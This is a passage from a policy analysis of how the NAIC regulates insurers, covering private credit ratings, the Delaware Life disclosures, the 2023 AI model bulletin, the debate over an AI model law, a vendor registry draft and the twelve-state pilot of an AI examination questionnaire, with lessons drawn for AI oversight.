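The office must publish an anonymised summary within 45 days of a removal, and the insurer can ask for the rating back in a later year.

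Insurers have reason to want safeguards, because a lower grade can suddenly require them to hold much more capital against an investment. But the threshold is so high that the average gap in the 2023 comparison, 2.74 notches, would not have met it. An insurer whose ratings are all two notches too high could hold too little capital across its portfolio without any case reaching the regulators. The NAIC expects to use the power only in "the most egregious circumstances", so it will do little about ratings that are moderately too high.

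A better remedy would be to check the rating agencies themselves. The NAIC is developing a framework for this with the accounting firm PwC. After comments on a draft, regulators asked in August for a revised version, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026). Until the framework is in force, regulators have to catch weak ratings one security at a time.

Lucas reported in June that the NAIC was reviewing insurers' investments in AI data centres, some of which had investment-grade ratings while still under construction. The review covers the tenants' credit, the exit clauses in their leases and the builders' record of delays and cost overruns.

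### Delaware Life and Senator Warren's questions

In June 2026 two insurers controlled by the financier Mark Walter, Delaware Life and Clear Spring Life and Annuity, disclosed grand jury subpoenas. Federal investigators wanted to know whether the companies had properly reported billions of dollars in loans to businesses linked to Walter. Such loans are legal, but insurers must label them so that regulators can see when a company is lending to its owner's other interests. Delaware Life had reported about $1.4 billion in related-party investments, or 3% of its total. After an internal review prompted by the subpoenas, it raised the figure to more than $17 billion, or 39%, according to *Warren presses insurance regulators for answers on private credit ties* (Sellers, 2026). Together, the two insurers had failed to label more than $20 billion in loans correctly.

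Nobody has accused Walter of wrongdoing, and the holding company says no one was harmed. But an error of this size went uncorrected under the state system until federal prosecutors asked. Recognising a borrower as an affiliate requires ownership records and persistence more than advanced modelling.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the NAIC on 11 September. She asked whether it was checking other insurers for the same conduct and whether the industry needed stronger federal or state safeguards. Claims Journal's *Warren Presses Insurance Watchdogs for Answers Amid Walter Probe* (2026) noted that critics of state regulation have long worried that insurers choose the most lenient state and that officials bend rules to attract them.

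Marc Rowan, chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, also made that criticism from inside the industry. He blamed Delaware's regulators for missing the error and warned that states could weaken the whole industry by loosening rules to attract insurers. Apollo helped bring private credit into life insurance and competes with Walter's companies, so it gains if regulators treat those companies as an exception. Rowan's argument about states' incentives is still sound, and it matches what happened with captives.

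The NAIC replied on 24 September, rejecting the idea of a "regulatory vacuum" and describing its recent work as the state system "adapting prudential standards as markets evolve", according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). It listed better reporting, a tighter definition of a bond and the new power over ratings. It would not say whether anyone had taken action over the two insurers, and referred those questions to Delaware's insurance department.

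That referral was legally correct, since Delaware is responsible for its own insurers, but it also shows the limit of the association's accountability. Warren asked about a national problem, and the NAIC described the general rules and referred her to one state for the facts. The NAIC had been similarly confident in 2022, when it told Senator Sherrod Brown that states needed no federal help overseeing insurers owned by private equity firms, according to ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Rejects Need for Federal Help With Private Equity-Owned Life Insurers* (2022).

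### The case for the NAIC

Defenders of state regulation can point out that hundreds of banks failed during the 2008 financial crisis and the years after it, but very few life insurers did. Capital rules helped, as did the slow pace at which life insurers pay claims. But AIG needed a huge federal rescue, partly because its life insurers had lost heavily on a securities-lending programme, and two other large life insurance groups, Hartford and Lincoln, took capital from the Treasury. The 2009 formula and the rapid growth of captives also made insurers look better capitalised in those years than they would have under the earlier rules.

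The NAIC has also kept correcting its rules. Since January 2025 insurers have had to classify bonds by their economic substance, which makes it harder to present a riskier investment as a bond. From the end of 2026 they must also report much more about their private investments. In August 2026 the NAIC adopted new capital charges for collateralized loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of company loans, according to *NAIC Report: 2026 Summer National Meeting*, a summary by the law firm Willkie. By October life insurers were resisting a proposed capital change for other asset-backed securities, according to *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026). The NAIC would be unlikely to keep pursuing changes that provoke the industry if the industry had wholly captured it.

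The size of the danger is also uncertain. Capstone's *Insurers’ Increasing Exposure to Private Credit Attracts Regulators’ Scrutiny* cites an A.M. Best estimate that life and annuity insurers have about $1 trillion in private credit, out of $6 trillion invested. ICLE's *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* uses a narrower definition and puts private credit at roughly 6% of life insurers' general-account assets, which it calls "material, but modest". The current administration sides with the NAIC. After a meeting in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the administration "a strong supporter of the state-based system" in a statement the NAIC published.

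The main weakness in this defence is that the NAIC acted late. It let insurers convert agency ratings automatically for more than twenty years before it had a working way to challenge one. It adopted its rule on captives after insurers had moved hundreds of billions of dollars into them. Each correction was technically competent, but by then many insurers had built their business around the old rule and had a lot to lose from a strict new one.

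### Influence and secrecy

Insurers can influence the NAIC without doing anything improper. They pay most of its costs through fees and send experts to nearly every meeting, while policyholders rarely know that the meetings exist. Many commissioners also hold office for only a few years, and insurers, their law firms and their trade groups are natural employers for them afterward. A commissioner hoping for such a job has a reason to avoid antagonizing the industry. That is a risk, but the public record of these disputes does not show that a job offer changed any decision, and state politics and honest disagreement could explain the same decisions.

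Outsiders could tell more easily if they could read the correspondence. Public-records laws generally apply to government agencies, and the NAIC is a private non-profit. People can request documents from a state department, which may hold copies of some of them, but the NAIC decides what it releases itself. It publishes minutes of many meetings, but its open-meetings policy allows closed sessions for regulators on subjects such as individual companies and advice from NAIC staff. The working groups on investments and ratings held at least five closed sessions between mid-May and the end of July 2026.

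Some of this secrecy is necessary, because discussing a troubled insurer in public could cause a run on it. That reason did not apply to the withdrawn ratings report, which dealt with groups of securities. If a state agency had withdrawn it, a journalist could have requested the emails about the decision, subject to the usual exemptions. Kevin Hennosy, a longtime critic of the NAIC, drew a similar contrast between New York, "a regulatory agency", and the NAIC in his column *The shadow knows?*.

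### Which of these problems AI regulators would share

Competition between states for headquarters would probably be weaker in AI than in insurance, at least at first. An AI developer cannot escape New York's law by moving to Delaware if the law covers any company whose models New Yorkers use. States compete for insurers' headquarters because they agreed to defer to the home state's regulator on solvency. AI regulators would create the same competition if they let a developer's home state take the lead and stopped checking its work. States also compete for data centres, which could make a governor reluctant to offend a developer planning to build one.

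The use of captives has a closer parallel in AI, because a developer could put a risky model in an affiliate or joint venture that falls outside the law's definition of a regulated company. Regulators would need rules that cover the whole corporate group, and the right to see the affiliate's records wherever the affiliate is based.

Private credit ratings are the most direct warning for AI oversight. If AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators, they will have the same reason as insurers to prefer lenient ones, and the evaluators will know it. An association could assign the evaluators itself, or regularly repeat a sample of their tests and publish how the results compare. It should do this before developers come to depend on lenient assessments. It should also not read too much into a clean report. In August, auditors told the NAIC's investment task force that an unqualified audit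 opinion does not mean every investment is free of valuation errors, and a safety audit will have similar limits.

The mortgage formula shows how a regulator can measure the wrong thing. A test of how an AI model usually behaves, like an estimate of expected loss, may reveal very little about a rare failure with terrible consequences. An association could have excellent evaluators and still set a standard that requires them to test only the average case.

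The revolving door may be worse in AI than in insurance, because few people can evaluate the most capable models and many of those people have worked for the developers. Banning anyone who has worked for a developer would leave the association without expertise. Waiting periods and disclosure of financial interests would be more practical. States could also make the association subject to public-records law from the start, with exemptions for trade secrets and dangerous technical details, instead of letting it decide how open to be.

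## The 2023 AI bulletin and the dispute over a binding model law

The NAIC acted sooner on AI than it had on captives and credit ratings, adopting principles in 2020 and a model bulletin in 2023. But a bulletin gives regulators no new powers, and commissioners have since disagreed about whether to follow it with a model law.

### From principles to a bulletin

The NAIC's August 2020 principles cover fairness and ethics, accountability, compliance with the law, transparency, and security. They are based on the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Hilton (2023) reported in *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over ‘bias’* that regulators added language encouraging insurers to take active steps against proxy discrimination. Proxy discrimination means relying on an apparently neutral trait, such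 as a postcode, that stands in for a protected one, such as race.

Nobody could examine an insurer against principles this general, and regulators knew little about how insurers were using AI. The NAIC therefore surveyed larger insurers on behalf of groups of states. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, bring the results together:

| Type of insurer | Survey year | Companies answering | Using, planning to use or exploring AI |
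|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 84% |

Actual use was lower, because the percentages include companies that were still experimenting. The life and health surveys also counted the generalized linear model (GLM), the industry's ordinary pricing tool, as machine learning. In the life survey, 34% of companies were using AI in underwriting and 18% in pricing, according to a summary in the law firm Sidley's *Regulatory Update*. Still, the surveys gave small departments useful new information. North Dakota's department took part in all four and could hardly have run them alone.

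Some insurers told the surveyors that they were holding back from AI until regulators gave guidance. The NAIC published a first draft of the bulletin in July 2023 and revised it twice, according to Fenwick's *Best Practices for Utilizing AI/ML Tools*. The technology committee approved it on 1 December and the full membership on 4 December. The final vote was unanimous, according to BakerHostetler's *NAIC Adopts Model Bulletin on Artificial Intelligence*.

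### What the bulletin asks of insurers

The NAIC (2023) built the bulletin on its position that existing insurance law applies to AI. At a minimum, an insurer's decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory. For its authority the bulletin relies on five existing model acts:

- the unfair trade practices act
- the unfair claims settlement practices act, on how insurers investigate and pay claims
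- the corporate governance disclosure act, under which insurers report how they are run
- the property and casualty rating law, on what insurers may charge
- the market conduct surveillance law, which sets out how departments investigate insurers

The template has a blank beside each act where the department inserts the matching state statute. The bulletin therefore has no more legal force than the laws the state's legislature has already passed.

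The bulletin defines an AI system as a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations, content or other output influencing decisions. This seems broad enough to cover an ordinary generalized linear model as well as a chatbot, so an insurer would struggle to argue that its model is too simple to count. The bulletin defines "adverse consumer outcome" much more narrowly, as a decision that harms a customer and also violates a standard the department already enforces, so a steep price rise counts only if it is unlawful.

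Every insurer should have a written AIS Program, run by senior managers who answer to the board. The program can be part of the company's existing risk management and can draw on an outside framework, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Insurers judge how much control each system needs. They should consider what the system decides, how badly it could hurt a customer, how much humans take part, how well the company can explain the result, and how much it relies on vendors.

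| Part of the programme | What the insurer should do | What a regulator may request |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Assign responsibility for each system from design to retirement, and train staff | The written programme, evidence that the company adopted it, policies and training materials |
| Risk controls | Keep an inventory of predictive models, check the source and quality of data, protect customers' information | The inventory, plus the data sources and thresholds of any model under investigation |
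| Testing | Validate each system and retest it "as necessary" | Records of validation, testing and audits, including checks for drift |
| Vendors | Investigate the vendor and, where possible, contract for audit rights and cooperation with regulators | The insurer's checks on the vendor, the contract and any audits |

Drift is the decline in a model's performance as conditions diverge from those in its training data. If repair costs jump, for example, a fraud model trained on older claims might start flagging honest customers. One suggested check is to compare the model's performance in use with its performance on unseen data during development.

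Suppose a department investigates an insurer that uses a vendor's software to pick out suspicious claims, and finds that the software flags 8% of claims from one neighbourhood and 4% from another. The department can request the programme, the inventory, the validation records and the vendor's contract. But the bulletin does not help the examiner decide whether the gap is acceptable or how many false alarms are too many. The NAIC set no numerical tests or thresholds, no timetable for retesting and no new penalties. Insurers also do not have to show a system to anyone before using it, except in filings the state already required.

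The NAIC left these things out deliberately, and the bulletin lets insurers show in other ways that they comply with the law. A good argument for this caution is that few people in 2023 could have written a sound numerical test for every use of AI in every kind of insurance, and a bad test might have lasted for years, as the mortgage formula did.

The missing detail is most troublesome for departments that have no specialists to devise their own tests. Cole and colleagues propose recommended testing intervals, baseline tests of fairness, accuracy and drift, and suggested wording for telling customers that AI contributed to a decision against them. They would also have insurers report their AI use with their annual statements.

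### Which states have issued it

On 1 May 2026 the NAIC (2026) listed 24 states and the District of Columbia as having adopted the bulletin.

| Period | New adoptions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 13 | Alaska (the first), Connecticut, Illinois, Pennsylvania |
| July–December 2024 | 8 | Michigan, Iowa, Massachusetts |
| January–June 2025 | 3 | Delaware, New Jersey, Wisconsin |
| July–December 2025 | 1 | Hawaii |
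| January–April 2026 | 0 | – |

Twenty-four jurisdictions adopted the bulletin in less than 16 months. It spread much faster than the NAIC's data security law, probably mostly because a commissioner can issue a bulletin without going through the legislature. Adoption then almost stopped, and much of the South, including Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, has not adopted the bulletin.

Four states issued their own guidance or rules. Texas issued a bulletin in 2020 and California in 2022, before the NAIC finished its own, and New York sent insurers a circular letter in July 2024. Colorado went furthest by adopting a binding regulation. California, New York and Texas are the states with the most actuaries, so they had the least need for a shared text.

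The first states to adopt the bulletin did so with "minor customization", according to the National Law Review. By April 2026 an NAIC representative was saying that about half the states had adopted it in full or in part, which suggests that some made larger changes. The NAIC's list cannot confirm this, because it does not show whether a state's version contains every element of the bulletin.

The list is also a poor guide to technical capacity, because a commissioner does not need specialists to sign a notice. Michigan's department, which listed no staff actuaries in 2020, has issued the bulletin, while the much better staffed Texas department has not.

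The NAIC turned to putting the bulletin into practice only in April 2026, more than two years after the vote. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that Dorothy Andrews, a data scientist and actuary on the NAIC's staff, opened a discussion of how regulators "might operationalize the bulletin now that it's adopted". Ideas included a four-level ranking of AI systems by risk and "model cards", which are short standard summaries of how a system works and what data it uses. Regulators and insurers both said they would need more staff and training.

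One presenter's example shows how broad that training would have to be. Drivers in one community may have more speeding tickets because police patrol it more heavily. An actuary's mathematical analysis of the insurer's data could confirm that tickets predict claims but would not reveal the heavier policing.

Enforcement is hard to trace to the bulletin. A department that fined an insurer over an algorithm would have to rely on a statute, such as the one on unfair trade practices, and might have done so without the bulletin. A better sign of progress is whether departments ask insurers for the information the bulletin describes. Twelve states have been doing something close to this in a pilot of the Supplement, the NAIC's questionnaire on insurers' AI. In December 2026, Connecticut, an early adopter, went further and proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026,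 *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

### The argument over "bias"

The last dispute before the NAIC adopted the bulletin was about the word "bias". An earlier draft defined it, and the committee removed the definition after insurers objected that legislatures had never used the term, according to Sidley. The word stayed in five passages. One encourages insurers to test their models for errors and bias, and the other four list "bias analysis and minimization" among the data practices an insurer should have and a regulator may ask about.

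Insurance law forbids "unfair discrimination", which in pricing generally means charging people different amounts when their expected costs are the same. Suppose drivers in one group cost an insurer $900 a year on average, drivers in another cost $750, and the insurer's model sets prices accordingly. The prices are probably lawful under that test. Someone looking for bias might still ask why the costs differ, and whether the model is using a neutral trait as a stand-in for race.

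Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC told the committee that the word "bias" created "a standard not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws". Birny Birnbaum, director of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, suggested replacing it with "unfair discrimination" in all five places. This would have met the insurers' stated objection, because the statutes use that phrase, but the suggestion made regulators uncomfortable. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, preferred to delete "bias", "because we don't really have agreement on what it is", and doubted that regulators could yet identify some of AI's unintentional effects.

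Birnbaum's wording would have made every test legally riskier for companies, which may explain the discomfort. A finding of unfair discrimination is evidence that the company broke the law, whereas a finding of bias gives it something to investigate.

The committee left the text unchanged, with Iowa abstaining. Trade groups argued that "bias" did not match the legal standard the industry uses, according to ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text* (2023). In practice, though, an undefined word suits insurers fairly well, because each company can choose its own measure. A model might look unbiased if the insurer compares average error across groups, but biased if the insurer compares rejection rates. An examiner would need some expertise to notice that a company had picked the more flattering measure.

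Consumer advocates complained more broadly that the bulletin dropped some of the 2020 principles' language on discrimination. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, said in December 2023 that, more than three years after the principles, regulators were "no closer" to specific requirements that would protect people.

### For and against a model law

In May 2025 the NAIC's working group on big data and AI asked for comments on whether it should write a model law. The NAIC's *AI Request for Information* (2025) calls the bulletin an important first step, "but not the last step". It groups the possible requirements under governance, transparency and accountability. The working group also asked whether existing law was sufficient, whether one law should cover all kinds of insurance, whether small insurers should have lighter duties, and whether vendors needed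 a separate law.

A model law could create duties and penalties specific to AI, which a bulletin cannot. But each state legislature would have to pass it, probably without pressure from the NAIC's accreditation program, which covers only solvency.

The working group's members disagreed about a model law when they met on 29 September 2025. Ommen thought a law "might be premature". He argued that regulators needed to know what insurers were doing before deciding on further rules, and that they would learn this from the bulletin and the planned questionnaire. Michael Conway, Colorado's commissioner, called it "vitally important" to start on a model law or regulation. He said other state and federal bodies would step in if insurance regulators did not act.

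Ross (2025) reported that Colton Schulz of North Dakota's department, also at the meeting, wanted an analysis of what a law would add to the bulletin, which his state was still rewriting in its own language. Mary Block of Vermont's department said her state was considering making insurers disclose what data they use. Vermont already had a statute that would allow this, but Block said having a model to borrow from would make it much easier. Conway called disclosure a "logical first step" and expected the NAIC to go further eventually. Ten days later Nathan Houdek, Wisconsin's commissioner, said the question was whether a model law had "overwhelming support", and that this was still undecided.

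Ommen's case for waiting is good for technical requirements, because a test written into statute in 2025 could soon have been out of date, and many departments could not have run it. The case is weaker for disclosure, because the useful facts, such as what data a company collected about a customer, do not depend much on how the technology develops. In Hilton (2025), *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, Kochenburger replied that people could always call any work on AI premature because the technology keeps changing.

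Conway's main argument was about who would regulate insurers, more than about any particular harm to customers. In August 2026 he gave an example from his own state, which Ross (2026) reported in *NAIC summer 2026*. That year Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general broad authority over AI but left out insurers, because a 2021 law already put their use of AI under the insurance commissioner. Insurers had resisted that law, but Conway said they were now "exceptionally happy" to have it because it kept them with a regulator they knew.

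Fear of losing jurisdiction also led state regulators to create accreditation, but this time Congress is sending mixed signals. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, members of both parties wanted some framework for AI in insurance, and Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's chairman, was open to one from "standard-setting bodies". A federal moratorium would instead restrict what states can require.

The NAIC's own lobbying against a moratorium also gives opponents of a model law an argument. Sonnichsen and colleagues present states as already supervising AI effectively under existing legal authority, so an insurer could fairly ask why the states need a new law.

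The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a group of state lawmakers that writes its own model laws, introduced a rival draft in 2025, based on a bill that had failed in Florida. The draft would require a qualified person to make any decision to deny all or part of a claim, after checking the accuracy of any AI system's output. Insurers would have to keep detailed records of what that person did.

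The NCOIL draft covers denied claims but not pricing or decisions about whom to insure. Even a weak department could enforce it fairly easily, because an examiner can check whether somebody reviewed an algorithm's output without understanding the algorithm. The records could also expose token reviews, such as those by someone who signs 300 denials in an eight-hour day, an average of 96 seconds each. Reviewers who take their time but still defer to the software would be harder to detect. Insurers' trade associations called the draft premature and objected to applying one approach to all kinds of AI and insurance. NCOIL planned to return to the draft in November 2025.

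By late August 2026 the NAIC still had no AI model law. Conway argued that half the states had adopted the bulletin and that this showed "a broad understanding that we need to move in the space". But Iowa issued the bulletin in November 2024, and its commissioner later argued for waiting, so a state's adoption of the bulletin is weak evidence of whether it wants a law. The working group's immediate aim was to finish the Supplement and adopt it at the NAIC's autumn meeting, according to the NAIC (2026).

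### Registering data and model vendors

Insurance departments license insurers, but many insurers buy data and models from companies the departments do not license. The insurer remains legally responsible for the results. A regulator who wants to know how a model works may therefore have to ask the insurer, which may not know or may have agreed not to say. Cole and colleagues report that in the NAIC's surveys, about 16% of home insurers and 12% of health insurers said they used outside data or models under contracts that limited what regulators could learn.

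Draft minutes from the NAIC (2025) describe one such case. A regulator could not get the information it needed from a vendor, so it drafted a bulletin telling insurers to stop using that vendor. The information arrived soon afterwards. The threat worked because the regulator could cut off the vendor's customers. A vendor would presumably worry less about losing business in Wyoming than in Texas, so a small state has more to gain from making requests jointly with other states.

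In December 2025 a working group proposed that vendors register before insurers could use their products. The proposal, the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), would have covered most uses of AI that directly affect customers and let a state demand a full filing and disapprove a model. Vendors would also have needed approval of their governance, meaning their internal rules for building and checking models. The draft left a blank for who would give that approval, with a single state, a lead regulator or a committee as possibilities. The choice matters a great deal to a state with little technical capacity, because it could rely on someone else's review if a lead regulator or a committee gave the approval.

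The life insurers' trade group ACLI objected that the draft did not clearly identify the regulatory gap it was meant to fill. It wanted to drop data vendors, limit the scheme to AI models for pricing, underwriting and claims, and make registration voluntary. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) reported consensus at the NAIC group's March 2026 meeting on a registry focused on governance, starting with pricing and underwriting. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) noted that industry comments might narrow the requirements further. The draft that followed in July, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is much narrower.

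| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required before insurers use the product | Voluntary |
| Uses covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization reviews, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Kinds of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
| Where vendors register | With each state or in a national database | In a registry run by the NAIC |
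| Approval of governance | Yes, by a body still to be chosen | None |
| If a vendor withholds information | A state may disallow its model | A state may bar insurers from using its model or data |

Under the July draft, a vendor that registers would name its owners and responsible officers, describe how it governs its data and models, and list the insurers that bought them. For each model it would document the purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. It would report important changes and commit to answering regulators' requests by set deadlines. Every year, a senior leader with relevant technical expertise would attest that the governance works and that the products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them.

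The vendors that resist regulators' questions are the least likely to register voluntarily. The attestation could deter others, because it asks a software company to vouch for its compliance with dozens of states' laws. The draft does keep one strong incentive, regulators' power to bar insurers from using a product if its vendor won't answer their questions. ACLI had asked for voluntary registration, but the change also had a legal reason. The December draft acknowledged that regulators would have only "limited regulatory jurisdiction" over vendors, so many states would probably have needed a new statute to make registration compulsory, while a voluntary registry could open much sooner.

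The registry would also give every department a list of which vendors supply which insurers in its state, which few departments could compile alone. But the NAIC would share material that a vendor marks confidential only with states that have the legal authority to keep it confidential, and the draft warns that some states may have to amend their statutes first. A small department in a state with broad public-records laws could therefore join the registry and still not see the documents it most needs.

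Comments on the July draft closed on 5 August. The working group heard from the commenters a week later but did not adopt the framework, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Claims handling is outside this first phase, although 80% of car insurers in the 2021 survey were using AI for it or considering doing so.

The July draft probably leaves out the developers of general-purpose AI models too, because it defines a model vendor as a company that supplies pricing or underwriting models for insurers. If an insurer builds its own underwriting tool on a frontier developer's language model, the insurer is responsible for the tool and the developer has no reason to register. An insurance department would have to rely on the insurer's contract with the developer, or on whichever agency oversees the developer, to learn how the underlying model was tested.

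## The twelve-state pilot of an AI examination questionnaire

The 2023 bulletin lists what a department may request from an insurer, but an examiner still has to decide what to ask first and what counts as a good answer. In March 2026, twelve states began piloting a common questionnaire, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The pilot is the most direct test so far of whether an association can help states examine AI, because the twelve states sent the questions to insurers and discussed the replies with one another.

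### How the states ran the pilot

The twelve states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The NAIC's project plan, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), lists ten of them. Louisiana had signed up by mid-February, and California joined last. New York and Texas, which along with California have the most actuaries, did not take part.

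Each state chose participants from the insurers based there. Most states picked between one and ten companies and two picked more than ten, according to March minutes from the NAIC (2026). The pilot therefore probably covered at least 30 companies. Health insurers were the smallest group.

The pilot states were supposed to meet monthly but met nearly every week. The meetings included training in data science, compliance and governance, and regulators discussed the answers they expected from companies. For a department where nobody has built a model, these meetings may have been more useful than the questionnaire, because an examiner puzzled by an answer could ask regulators from eleven other states how they would interpret it.

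Some states asked the questions during a market conduct or financial examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate inquiry, according to August minutes from the NAIC (2026). States could also change the questions or add their own. This flexibility made it easier for states to join the pilot but makes the results harder to compare. Answers also tend to be more useful in an examination, where the examiner can check them against the company's records.

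The states surveyed the participating companies about the experience until the end of September. The NAIC planned three more drafts:

| Version | Timing | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Introduced at the end of August, with 30 days for comment | The states' experience and the first survey replies |
| 6.0 | October, with 14 days for comment | Later survey replies, final input from the states and comments on 5.0 |
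| 7.0 | Vote at the Fall National Meeting in November | Comments on 6.0 |

The schedule left about six weeks between the planned end of the pilot and the vote, and the NAIC warned that some states might not finish by 30 September.

### The four exhibits

Version 5.0 has four parts, called exhibits. A department can send the first and skip the rest if the insurer's use of AI turns out to be limited or low-risk.

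In Exhibit A, the insurer mainly counts its AI systems and the models inside them. The form has a row for each of twelve parts of the business, such as underwriting, claims and reinsurance, and one for anything else. In each row, the insurer enters how many AI systems it uses and how many of those it introduced recently. It then counts the models, with separate columns for those that directly affect customers and those that could have a material effect on the insurer's finances. The form divides both groups into generalized linear models (GLMs), generative or agentic models, and all other models. One system can contain several models. A claims system, for example, might use one to read photographs of a damaged car and another to estimate the repair bill.

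In the second half of Exhibit A, the department requests documents showing how the insurer decides what is material and how it assesses risk, as well as an inventory of its models. The inventory should give each model's name, use, level of risk, and effects on customers and on the insurer's finances.

Exhibit B covers the AIS Program, the written programme for governing AI that the bulletin calls for, and comes in two forms. In the narrative form, the insurer explains, for example, what its board hears about AI, whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system. The other form is a checklist of 16 topics, and for each one the insurer gives the name and page number of the document that covers it. An inexperienced examiner can use the checklist quickly because a missing page number is easy to spot, but a page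 number shows only that the insurer has written something on the topic.

Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model, including who developed it, whether the insurer can modify it, what its limitations are, when the insurer last tested it and whether any regulator has taken action over it. The insurer sets the criteria for "high risk". A confident examiner could use the inventory to question a model that the insurer had rated as low risk, but a less experienced one will probably accept the insurer's list.

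Exhibit D lists 24 kinds of data, including weather, driving behaviour, social media, voice analysis, facial recognition and race, and leaves room for others. For each kind that a model uses, the insurer explains how it uses the data and names any outside supplier. This may be the most useful exhibit for a department without specialists, because an examiner needs no training in statistics to see why an insurer should explain the use of job history in a claims model.

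### One insurer with three models

Suppose a small state sends all four exhibits to a car insurer based there. The insurer sets prices with a generalized linear model (GLM), uses a vendor's model to flag suspicious claims, and has a customer chatbot built on a frontier developer's language model.

| Model | What the state would learn | What it could not verify from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing GLM | Its purpose, its data and when the insurer last tested it | Whether the factors fit the data and every variable belongs in the model |
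| Claims model | The vendor's name, the role of human staff and the insurer's account of its testing | How many honest customers it flags, and how often staff overrule it |
| Chatbot | That it exists, when it went live and which policies govern it | How often it misinforms customers about their coverage |

The state would learn a lot with little effort. It might not otherwise have known about the claims model or the chatbot, since neither would normally appear in a rate filing. The state could also consult the filing about the GLM and, if the insurer is large enough, ask the NAIC's pricing-model team for help, but that team would not help with the claims model or the chatbot.

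A correct answer about the claims model could still mislead the state. Exhibit C asks how the insurer tests a model's output and gives accuracy as one example. Suppose the insurer tested the model on 10,000 past claims, of which 200 were fraudulent. The model caught 180 of those and also flagged 620 honest claims. It was right about 9,360 claims, so the insurer can report an accuracy of 93.6%. But more than three quarters of the 800 claims it flagged were honest, and a model that never flagged any claim would have scored 98%. An examiner who knows this will ask for the number of false alarms, but nothing in Exhibit C would prompt other examiners to do so.

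The chatbot could be missing from the count of models that directly affect customers. Version 5.0's definition of direct impact centers on AI that makes or suggests decisions, such as those on eligibility, premiums or claims. A chatbot that only answers questions does neither, so the insurer could reasonably enter zero. But if it wrongly tells a customer that the policy excludes hail damage, the customer may never file a claim. The chatbot would still be included in the total number of systems, where an alert examiner might notice it.

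The state would not run any of the three models, because the Supplement contains no tests. It also could not tell from the answers whether the insurer had left out a fourth model.

### What changed during the pilot

The document was called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until summer 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the working group renamed it to reduce confusion about its purpose, since it is not a certification programme, a rating system or a new law. The new name is more accurate because examiners use the form to evaluate an insurer's account of its systems.

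The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary, explains most of the other changes from version 4.0 to 5.0. Version 5.0 adds separate counts for GLMs and for generative or agentic models. Without them, an insurer with 40 conventional pricing models looked the same in Exhibit A as one with 40 language models. Staff expect the separate counts to let regulators ask fewer questions of companies that use only one familiar type of model.

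The version of the questionnaire from before the pilot already covered machine learning, though Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the September draft as a broader pilot. The new text mainly explains the term, using generalized linear models as its example. The draft also lets regulators narrow their questions after seeing Exhibit A.

Other changes should give examiners more information. The request for a model inventory, which earlier drafts only implied, is now explicit. New questions cover how the insurer makes models explainable when they recommend or make decisions, and how it oversees vendor-developed models. The draft also defines agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal over several steps without needing human input at each step.

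Regulators also made clear that they want insurers to assess inherent risk, the risk before any controls. The pre-pilot checklist covered residual risk, the risk that remains after controls, so an insurer very confident in its controls could call almost any model safe.

The treatment of materiality is more troubling. Either the regulator sets a threshold or the insurer uses its own and explains it, so the choice is at least visible. But the Supplement takes its definition of materiality from the handbook for financial examinations, which defines it as the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. If a claims model underpaid 500 customers by $1,000 each, the total of $500,000 would be only 0.25% of a $200 million surplus, so it would probably not be material.

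The insurer would still count this model in Exhibit A as one that directly affects customers. But materiality is also supposed to influence which models are considered high risk, so the insurer might leave it out of Exhibit C. For market conduct work, regulators would do better to set a threshold based on how many customers a model affects and how badly it could harm any one of them.

### Insurers' objections and the regulators' answers

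Insurers' trade groups wanted a narrower questionnaire. At a February meeting, Karin Gyger of ACLI asked regulators to delete "augment" from Exhibit A, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). AI augments a decision when it suggests an answer to a human, and ACLI feared the word would bring almost anything into scope. Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs the working group, replied that the pilot should collect information broadly and that states might narrow the scope later. The word is still in version 5.0. It should stay, because a claims handler who nearly always accepts the software's suggestion is in effect letting the software decide.

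The groups had more success with other requests. Drafting notes on the pre-pilot version show that CAI, a group of annuity insurers, suggested adding "material" to several questions in Exhibit B. In version 5.0, the narrative questions about testing and vendors refer to material systems. Dave Snyder of APCIA objected to questions about "indirect" effects, and version 5.0 asks about direct ones. Snyder also wanted the definition of externally trained models to exclude general-purpose generative AI, but the definition contains no such exception.

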